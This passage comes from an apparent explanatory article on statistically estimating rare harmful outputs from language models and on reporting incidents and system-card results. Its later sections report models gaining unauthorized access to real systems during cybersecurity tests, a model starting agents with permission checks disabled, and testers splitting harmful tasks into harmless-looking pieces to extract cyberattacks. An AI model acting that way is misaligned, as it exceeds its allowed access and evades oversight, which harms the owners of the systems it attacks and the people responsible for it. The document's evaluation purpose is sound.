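A query with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that it usually answers harmfully. But taking more samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per query, but to more queries after 1,000 samples.

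With so many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the queries, even for a model that never gave a harmful one. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that this judge is more accurate than that. Only 17.9% of Olmo's queries had a flag, so the false-alarm rate on its answers can't have averaged much more than 1 in 50,000. False alarms at that rate would explain less than a quarter of the 74% of queries flagged for Llama-3.1-8B. They could explain more if Llama's answers are harder to judge, for example because they mix refusals with partial help.

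### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, and for a risk of one in a million it is still far too few. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and then reweighted them to recover the risk of the original model:

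estimated risk = (1/k) · sum of h(x) · p(x)/q(x) over the k sampled answers x

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If the altered model gives an answer 5,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/5,000. On average, the lower weight cancels the higher frequency, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

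Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000, and the altered model answers harmfully half the time. In the ideal case, it makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, so each has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A sample of 500 answers then contains about 250 harmful ones, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 5 million answers to be as precise.

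The actual reduction in samples was much smaller, because real weights are uneven. With importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to ordinary questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

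The estimates could be checked only against plain samples of 10,000 answers, and queries whose samples contained no harm were left out. The agreement between estimates and samples therefore covers only risks down to about 1 in 10,000. Some estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one query with Phi-4, which is too low to verify by plain sampling.

The estimated risk from that query also depends heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to defeat the safety training. The worst rewording of this query for Phi-4 raised the estimated risk from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, and the worst for Llama-3.1-8B raised it from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000.

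The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so these increases needed a separate check. Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain answers to each of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the worst rewordings. A low risk for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk will be low when the next user asks the same thing in different words.

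### When the weights have a heavy tail

Importance sampling makes harmful answers common by sampling from an altered model, but the weights that correct for the alteration can have a heavy tail of their own. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probability of an answer is a product over all its words, so small differences between the altered and original models multiply and can give a few answers enormous weights. This happens when the altered model rarely gives an answer that accounts for much of the original model's risk.

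Suppose again that the true risk is 1 in 10,000, but that two kinds of harmful answer each contribute half of it. The altered model gives the first kind half of the time and the second kind only once in 100,000 answers. The weights are 0.0001 for the first kind and 5 for the second. The second kind does not appear in 99.5% of samples of 500 answers, and the estimate in those samples is about 1 in 20,000, half the true value. In the remaining 0.5%, a single answer of the second kind raises the estimate to about 1 in 100.

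As with the mean of Pareto data, nearly every sample gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small. Here the standard error is only 4.5% of the estimate, even though the estimate is about half the true risk. Capping every weight at 0.01 would prevent the huge overestimates, but the estimate would stay near half the true risk no matter how many answers the evaluators drew.

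Judge errors can have a similar effect. In this example, the original model gives a harmless answer about twice as often as the altered model does, so harmless answers have a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer among the 500 as harmful, the estimate rises by about 2/500, which is 40 times the true risk.

To test estimators on much rarer events, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate independently, such as the appearance of a particular word in a short text. Their 319 events, on two small language models, had probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They trained a separate altered model for each event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For 60 events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 95% of the estimates made with 128 samples after training were within a factor of about 15 of the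 true value, on average. For word events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training was counted.

For more common events, training uses more compute than it saves. One event tested, three common words appearing in a given order, had a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, and estimating it with training took about 59 times as much compute as plain sampling. The results also come from events that a computer can recognize without error, whereas real harms need a judge to identify them.

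Average squared relative error is not a robust measure for these estimators, because a few large overestimates can dominate it. The squared relative error is 9,801 for an estimate 100 times too high, but 1 for an estimate of 0. A comparison of two methods can therefore depend on whether such overestimates happen to occur. Yang and colleagues instead measured how many powers of ten each estimate was off by, and reported the 95th percentile of these errors. This percentile is stable, but it does not show how large the worst 5% of errors are.

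Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argue that the measure used to judge estimates should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. An underestimate can hide a real danger, and an overestimate can waste auditors' time. They estimated how likely small models were to pick a given word in response to random input, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps, just as nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each make up a 1 in a billion event. It usually did best when both kinds of mistake were about equally harmful. When underestimates were much more harmful, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better.

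### Sampling without an altered model

Liu and colleagues avoid large weights by sampling only from the original model. Their method, the weighted ensemble, writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then copies answers in groups with few and drops some in groups with many, without changing each group's total weight. For example, an unfinished answer with a weight of 1/1,000 may become ten copies with a weight of 1/10,000 each, and each copy then continues at random. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful. Poor grouping makes the estimate imprecise but doesn't bias it. In a test with a harm rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping rule was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient.

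They also retested Angell and colleagues' method on StrongREJECT queries with Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each method five times, with 1,024 samples per run, and estimated the reference rate from 10,000 plain samples. The last column below adds the standard error plain sampling would have had with the same five runs.

| Type of harm | Reference rate | Error of importance sampling | Error of weighted ensemble | Standard error of plain sampling |
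|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble did better than importance sampling in all three cases, but plain sampling would probably have done better than both in the first two, where harm is not rare. In the third, the reference rate is based on about 25 harmful answers, so its 95% interval is about 0.16% to 0.37%, and an error of 26% is within that uncertainty. The comparison provides little evidence about risks of 1 in 10,000 or less, where evaluators most need such methods.

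### Forecasting the worst query

A deployed model also receives queries that no evaluator thought to test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the risks of a few hundred test queries to forecast the highest risk among many thousands of new ones. They first convert each query-level risk p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival probability, S(ψ), which is the share of queries with a score above ψ:

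log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The highest risk among n queries should be near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. The straight line corresponds to the exponential case, ξ = 0, of the generalized Pareto fit. Jones and colleagues assume this case and support it only by analogy to how training improves language models, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

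A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the risk, log p, by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a risk above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10^−4. The exponent is multiplied by 2/3, from −6 to −4. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 queries has a risk of 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 470, and the worst of 100,000 has a risk of 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60.

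Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the highest scores. If one query in 1,000 exceeded a risk of 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4 (about a third as high), the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 340, less than a fifth as high.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which makes −log p lognormal. Averaging their results over the deployment sizes gives these errors, in powers of ten:

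| Queries in the test | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Using ten times as many queries reduced the line's typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 20, but hardly improved the fit to all scores, which depends mostly on ordinary queries. That fit's estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

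A trimmed mean would discard the data that these forecasts depend on. With 1,000 queries, trimming 1% from each end removes all ten of the scores that determine the line. Trimming is just as incompatible with importance sampling, which deliberately samples more of the harmful answers that a trimmed mean leaves out. Because only ten scores determine the line, another test set could have given a noticeably different forecast.

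The forecast errors are themselves lopsided. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest risk, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in that 72% had been off by the full factor of ten, the other 28% would have to be off by a factor of about 2,500 on average. For the largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues single out, from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

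Most of these results use the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer, word for word, as a stand-in for query-level risk. Jones and colleagues chose it because they could calculate it in one step, although a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they drew up to 500 answers per query and checked them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. These risks were much higher to begin with, so there was less room for error. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the line through the ten highest scores again did better for individual questions, but for averages over sets of questions it had no clear advantage over the fit to all scores.

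Angell and colleagues offer importance sampling as a replacement for the stand-in. They estimated the risks of 7,725 reworded queries and used 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the rest. If F(t) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds t, for instance, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of the same query on both sides, which makes the task easier than predicting truly new queries. Without a fitted tail, the formula gives a probability of 0 for any risk higher than the worst one in the test.

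Small risks per query can add up to a large risk across a deployment. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from tests of 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### When real use differs from the test

All of these calculations assume that the test queries resemble real ones. Suppose evaluators find no harm in 10,000 conversations and report a bound of 3 in 10,000. If 1% of real queries are of a kind missing from the test, and one in ten of those gets a harmful answer, the true rate is 1 in 1,000, more than three times the bound. A larger test that omitted the same kind of query would push the bound further below the true rate.

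The definition of harm can change too, and samples from an altered model may then be of little use. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate from 0.4 to 2.9 per 10,000. Reusing the importance samples drawn for the old definition gave an estimate of 1.2 per 10,000, which was 58% too low, because the altered model had mostly written the most toxic stories and seldom the milder ones that now counted. Weighted-ensemble estimates from reused samples stayed within 15% of the true rate, because the original model had written all of those stories.

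Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, both to alter the model and to calculate the probability of each answer. An outside auditor who can only chat with the model has to use repeated sampling and exact intervals instead, unless the developer runs the calculation or grants access.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests would take six. They also did not study changes in the kinds of queries, but they suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release and updating the forecast as new queries come in. This helps with gradual changes, but not with users who adapt their queries to the model after its release.

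## How should incidents be counted and reported?

Once an assistant is in general use, its developer learns about harm mainly from incidents, which are often presented as a table of monthly counts. Suppose that over 24 months, there were no incidents in 19 months, one incident in each of three months, three in another month and 14 in the worst.

There were 20 incidents over 24 months, 14 of them in a single month. The median and both quartiles of the monthly counts are 0. A 5% trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest months, including the one with 14 incidents, and comes to 0.27 incidents a month. The plain mean is 0.83 incidents a month, but it does not show that 70% of the incidents happened in one month.

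### Clustered incidents

The usual model for counts is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that incidents happen independently of one another and at a constant rate λ per month. The probability of k incidents in a month is then

P(N = k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

In this distribution the variance equals the mean, but over the 24 months the variance is 8.3 (dividing by n − 1), about ten times the mean.

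That excess usually means that incidents share causes. A faulty update may affect thousands of users on the same day, or a trick for getting around the safety training may spread on a forum until the developer blocks it. One way to model this is to let the monthly rate itself vary at random, following a gamma distribution. The counts then follow the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

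variance = μ + μ²/k

Here μ is the mean, and k now measures how evenly the incidents are spread. The distribution approaches the Poisson as k grows, and a small k means strong clustering. Setting the formula equal to the observed variance gives k = 0.83²/(8.32 − 0.83), or about 0.09, which is very small.

| Incidents in a month | Months observed | Months expected, Poisson | Months expected, negative binomial |
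|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 10.4 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 to 13 | 1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 14 or more | 1 | 0.00000000001 | 0.3 |

A month as bad as the worst one would practically never happen under the Poisson model, but under the negative binomial the chance of at least one in two years is 24%. The negative binomial fit depends heavily on that month, however. Without it, the variance is only 1.8 times the mean.

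The negative binomial also has a light tail. With these values, the probability of a given monthly total falls by about 10% with each additional incident at high counts, and the probability of 100 or more incidents in a month is about 1 in 3 million. That figure is unreliable for a system in which a single faulty update can reach every user.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

A developer who reports 20 incidents might add the exact Poisson interval, which runs from 12.2 to 30.9. It works like the exact binomial interval and assumes the incidents are independent.

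If each of the five months with incidents had a single cause, there were only five independent events. The exact interval for five events is 1.6 to 11.7, or 6.5 to 47 incidents at an average of four per cause. This interval is still too narrow because it does not include the uncertainty in that average, which comes mostly from one month with 14 incidents.

A general rule follows from the same idea. If causes occur at random and each produces S incidents, then

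variance / mean = (average of S²) / (average of S)

The five clusters have sizes 1, 1, 1, 3 and 14, so the ratio is 208/20, or 10.4, close to the observed ratio of ten. A ratio of ten multiplies the standard error of the total by √10, or about 3.2, raising it from 4.5 to about 14. Subtracting two standard errors from 20 would give a negative number, so it is better to calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, where it runs from about 5 to 80.

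The correction works only if the average of S² is finite. If cluster sizes follow a power law with a Pareto exponent of 2 or less, the ratio tends to keep rising as the record gets longer, just as the sample standard deviation does. The number of victims per cyber event has an exponent of 0.74, far below 2. For such data, a developer should report the number of separate causes and the size of each cluster, because no single interval for the total is reliable.

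### Choosing the exposure

A report should also give the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the incidents occurred. Suppose 4 of the incidents occurred in the first year, when the developer's users had 5 million conversations, and the other 16 occurred in the second, when they had 50 million. The count quadrupled, but the rate fell from 0.8 to 0.32 per million conversations. If the first year's incidents had two separate causes and the second year's had three, the rate of causes fell by a larger proportion, from 0.4 to 0.06 per million, although five causes are too few to establish a trend.

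The meaning of an incident rate depends on the unit of exposure, such as users or messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time, those rates came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts was 0.05%. These figures describe users' mental state and do not measure how often ChatGPT's answers made it worse.

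A weekly share also doesn't determine a yearly one. With 0.15% of users showing signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. A developer can find the yearly share by counting distinct users over the whole year.

Road safety researchers have a better-established unit, the mile, and they count crashes separately by severity. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers on similar roads. They separately counted crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, so one crash could fall into more than one class. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, crashes with any injury were 96% less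 frequent than for human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%), and crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%).

Deaths are too rare for the same comparison at 56.7 million miles. Drivers in the United States have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have 0.7 deaths on average over that distance, and about an even chance of none. Publishing the mileage lets readers make this calculation and see that a record without deaths would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer than average.

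### How incidents come to light

Developers and regulators can count only the incidents that someone finds. The expected number on record is

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × share detected

A developer that improves its monitoring from detecting 10% of incidents to detecting 20% will record twice as many, even if the assistant hasn't changed. A search of old records may also produce a sudden cluster. If the 14 incidents in the worst month had happened over the previous two years and a new scan found them all at once, the assistant never had an unusually bad month. The record therefore needs to show both when each incident happened and when it was found.

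If two methods find incidents independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose automated monitoring finds 50 incidents, user complaints reveal 40, and 10 are on both lists. Monitoring caught a quarter of the incidents that users complained about (10 of 40). If it also caught a quarter of all incidents, there were 200 in total, of which 120 are on neither list. Severe incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

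Public databases have a more serious problem with detection. The AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports, and the OECD's incident monitor collects news articles automatically. Neither measures exposure, so a rising count could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest among journalists. Journalists are also more likely to cover severe cases. Suppose they report every catastrophe by assistant A, half of its moderate harms and 5% of its minor ones. A million conversations at the observed rates would produce 1,000 catastrophes, 3,000 moderate harms and 16,000 minor ones. The database would record 1,000, 1,500 and 800 of these, respectively, so catastrophes would make up 30% of recorded incidents but 5% of all incidents.

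Reporting severe incidents more often than mild ones makes tails look heavier than they are. If severities have Pareto exponent a and the chance of being reported grows like severity to the power b, the recorded severities have exponent a − b, up to the level at which every incident is reported. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the recorded exponent would be 1, and an analyst might conclude that the mean is infinite when it is 3 times the minimum severity.

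### Four cases in 481 million transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. This case combined all of the difficulties above. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company reviewed more than 141,000 records from its cybersecurity testing and blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that followed and found four cases, all in tests built by the same partner.

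Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, while four in 141,000 would be one in 35,000. A model can attack a real system only if it is connected to one, so the number of tests with a live connection, which is smaller than either total, is a more useful denominator for an evaluator who wants to know what these models do when they are mistakenly online.

The relative uncertainty is also larger if the four events were not independent. The exact 95% Poisson interval for four independent events is 1.1 to 10.2. But if the misunderstanding with one partner caused all four, there was only one independent event, with an interval of 0.03 to 5.6. The count also depends on how incidents are defined. The Next Web reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, which a record-keeper might enter as one incident or four.

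In its own assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop. None coordinated with other agents or tried to hide evidence. These criteria are useful because outsiders can check them against a transcript, and the company published one of the transcripts. However, they measure how badly the model behaved, not how much damage the owners of the attacked systems suffered. A model can do great damage through an innocent mistake, so an incident record should rate conduct and damage separately, preferably with someone other than the developer doing the rating.

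Anthropic has since changed how it detects such incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated monitors also searched transcripts of recent tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no resulting compromise of an outside system.

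After such a change, completed incidents should become rarer while recorded attempts become more common. A single total would mix the two. Reporting attempts, blocked attempts and completed incidents separately would show whether models try less often or the safeguards block more of their attempts.

### What a system card reports

Before releasing a model, large developers publish a system card, a long document with the results of their tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains these safety measures among others:

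| Safety measure | Result | Type of summary | Interval stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 94.67% | Rate | ±0.73 points |
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | Rate | ±14 points |
| Refusal of malicious coding requests | 90.3% | Rate | None |
| Refusal of malicious tasks on a computer | 85.71% | Rate | None |
| Score in a simulated voter-suppression campaign, without safety training | 29.5 out of 32 | Median of eight runs | None |
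| Attacks through hidden instructions that succeed within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% | Rate at three numbers of attempts | None |
| Similar attacks on coding tasks by a specially trained attacker | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | Two rates | None |
| Working around safeguards during internal use | Fewer than 0.01% of outputs | Upper limit on a rate | None |

Nearly all of these are pass/fail rates. None is a mean severity, a high quantile of severity or an expected shortfall.

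The first two rows show results for the model without the instructions it receives in Anthropic's chat product. With those instructions, the two rates rise to 99.53% and 94%. Small differences between high success rates are easier to judge as failure rates. Mythos 5, the previous version, gave harmless answers 97.09% of the time, so the failure rate rose from 2.9% to 5.3%, an increase of more than 80%.

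A failure rate does not show how bad the failures were. Anthropic explains in the text that most of the decline relative to Claude Opus 5, another recent model, came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to name a dose for an injection but then described in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades strictly, so many answers that discouraged drug use counted as failures because they included such details. Readers of the text learn that many of the failures were fairly mild, but the rate would still have been 5.3% if a few had been catastrophic.

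### Repeated tests are clusters too

The refusal rate of 90.3% for malicious coding requests comes from 61 prompts, each run ten times. If all 610 results were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±2.3 percentage points. But a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

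design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If each prompt got the same response on every run, ρ would be 1 and the design effect would be 10, the same factor as in the 24 months of incidents. The interval would be ±7.4 points.

The true interval lies between these extremes, and where it lies affects the comparison between models. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the same requests, a gap of 6.7 points. That gap is 3.5 standard errors if the runs are independent but 1.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would be more precise, but it requires the results for each prompt.

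For tests with a trained attacker, the card shows some of the clustering by giving both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios to make the model follow hidden instructions. Of these attempts, 9.26% succeeded, but nine scenarios had no successes. If every attempt had the same 9.26% chance, all 40 scenarios would almost certainly have had at least one success, so the model was much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

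The two rates also differ in how much a safeguard appears to help. When the company added detectors for hidden instructions, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 78%, to 2.05%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by only 42%, from 31 to 18. The share of successful attempts matters if attackers get one try, and the number of vulnerable scenarios matters if they can keep trying. Listing the success rate for each of the 40 scenarios would show both, as well as how vulnerable the worst scenario was.

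In a separate benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, run by the testing company Gray Swan, five of 7,124 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the exact interval for the success rate is 0.02% to 0.16%. Most of the successes were in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. In those tasks, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 1.0% overall, so the overall figure understates the risk for someone who mainly uses the model that way.

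### Medians, maxima and searches that find nothing

The card's only median in the table summarizes eight simulated influence campaigns. A malicious user could run eight campaigns and keep the best, so the maximum would be more relevant than the median. The choice makes little difference for this model, because its median is 29.5 and the scale ends at 32. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, with a median of 18.5, the best run could have scored anywhere from 18.5 to 32.

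Tests of dangerous knowledge sometimes report the maximum. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on a biology exercise in which experts graded reports written with the model's help. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The highest score is the right one to use because one feasible plan could be enough to cause a disaster, but it tends to rise with the number of teams, so it should be reported with that number. Mowshowitz also asks what score would have led the company to a different decision. Unless a threshold is fixed in advance, the decision is left to judgement even when the summary is well chosen.

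Outside testers often report finding nothing, which is informative only if they also describe how they searched. Anthropic describes the search by Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks from Fable 5.1. Of the 11 possible failures the testers reported, one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, and four of those sessions led to a working attack, each time with the help of a weaker model. Applying the rule of three to the 6,500 requests would overstate the evidence, because many of them were steps in the same few attempts. Independent strategies would be a better unit of exposure, though they are harder to count.

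According to the card's summary, internal monitoring of the model's ordinary work found that it worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That could still be almost 100 cases per million, and they could range from a harmless shortcut to the start of a serious incident. The summary describes the types of case, including very rare ones in which the model started other agents with permission checks switched off. A count for each type would let readers see whether the more serious ones become more common from one model to the next.

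### Choosing which result to announce

When a developer has dozens of measures, which one it puts in the headline can matter more than whether it reports a mean or a median. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model adds that, among models tested as coding and computer-use agents without the additional safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests least often. Both statements can be true, since an average over thousands of scenarios can improve while one kind of failure becomes more common.

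Anthropic's scores are comparable only within the same system card, because the company reruns older models when it updates a test, and their scores change from one card to the next. Different companies also use different tests. For that reason, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares how transparent and verifiable the reporting is in cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and does not try to rank the models.

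### Reporting in safety benchmarks

Anthropic's reliance on pass/fail rates is typical. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on such rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Of the 210 benchmarks, 94% acknowledged uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Most benchmarks gave a single figure without a confidence interval.

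Yu and colleagues recommend calling these results observed frequencies rather than probabilities of harm, and combining them with estimates of how often the tested situation occurs in real use. Suppose an assistant fails on 5.3% of harmful requests. It gives 53 harmful answers per million requests if one request in 1,000 is harmful, but about 5 if one in 10,000 is. Two products with the same benchmark score can therefore differ tenfold in how many harmful answers they give.

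They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment, because benchmarks leave out some situations. This fits poorly with their first recommendation. Benchmarks usually consist of requests chosen to provoke failures, so the failure rate per request can be far lower in ordinary use than in the test. The lower bound makes sense only for requests of the same kind, and only if real users are more inventive than the testers.

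Their advice on severity is more useful for judging the tail. A benchmark should state whether its levels are equally spaced, increase like a power law or mark a threshold for catastrophe. A reader of a 1-to-5 scale needs to know whether a 5 is five times as bad as a 1 or 10,000 times as bad. They point to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for security flaws and the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine as models.

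### Formats that show the tail

A pass/fail rate shows how common failures are but not how severe the worst ones are, and an incident count without exposure shows neither. Rates by severity class do show the tail if the classes extend far enough and the top class, unlike the 5 in MIT's incident tracker, is not a catch-all. Classes that grow by factors of ten solve most of this problem, and a developer can describe each incident in the top class individually, with an estimate of the damage.

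For the two invented assistants, such a report might look like this:

| Severity | Assistant A, per 1,000 conversations | 95% interval | Assistant B, per 1,000 conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 to 26 | 600 | 569 to 631 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.7 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |

The intervals assume that conversations are independent. In the table, B does minor harm far more often, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. We cannot tell from the test which assistant causes more catastrophes (last row).

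A complete report would also cover how the evaluators chose the conversations, how they looked for harm, whether any incidents shared a cause, and what happened in A's catastrophic conversation. If that conversation involved a bug that the developer has since fixed, the rate of 1 in 1,000 would apply only to the earlier version of A.
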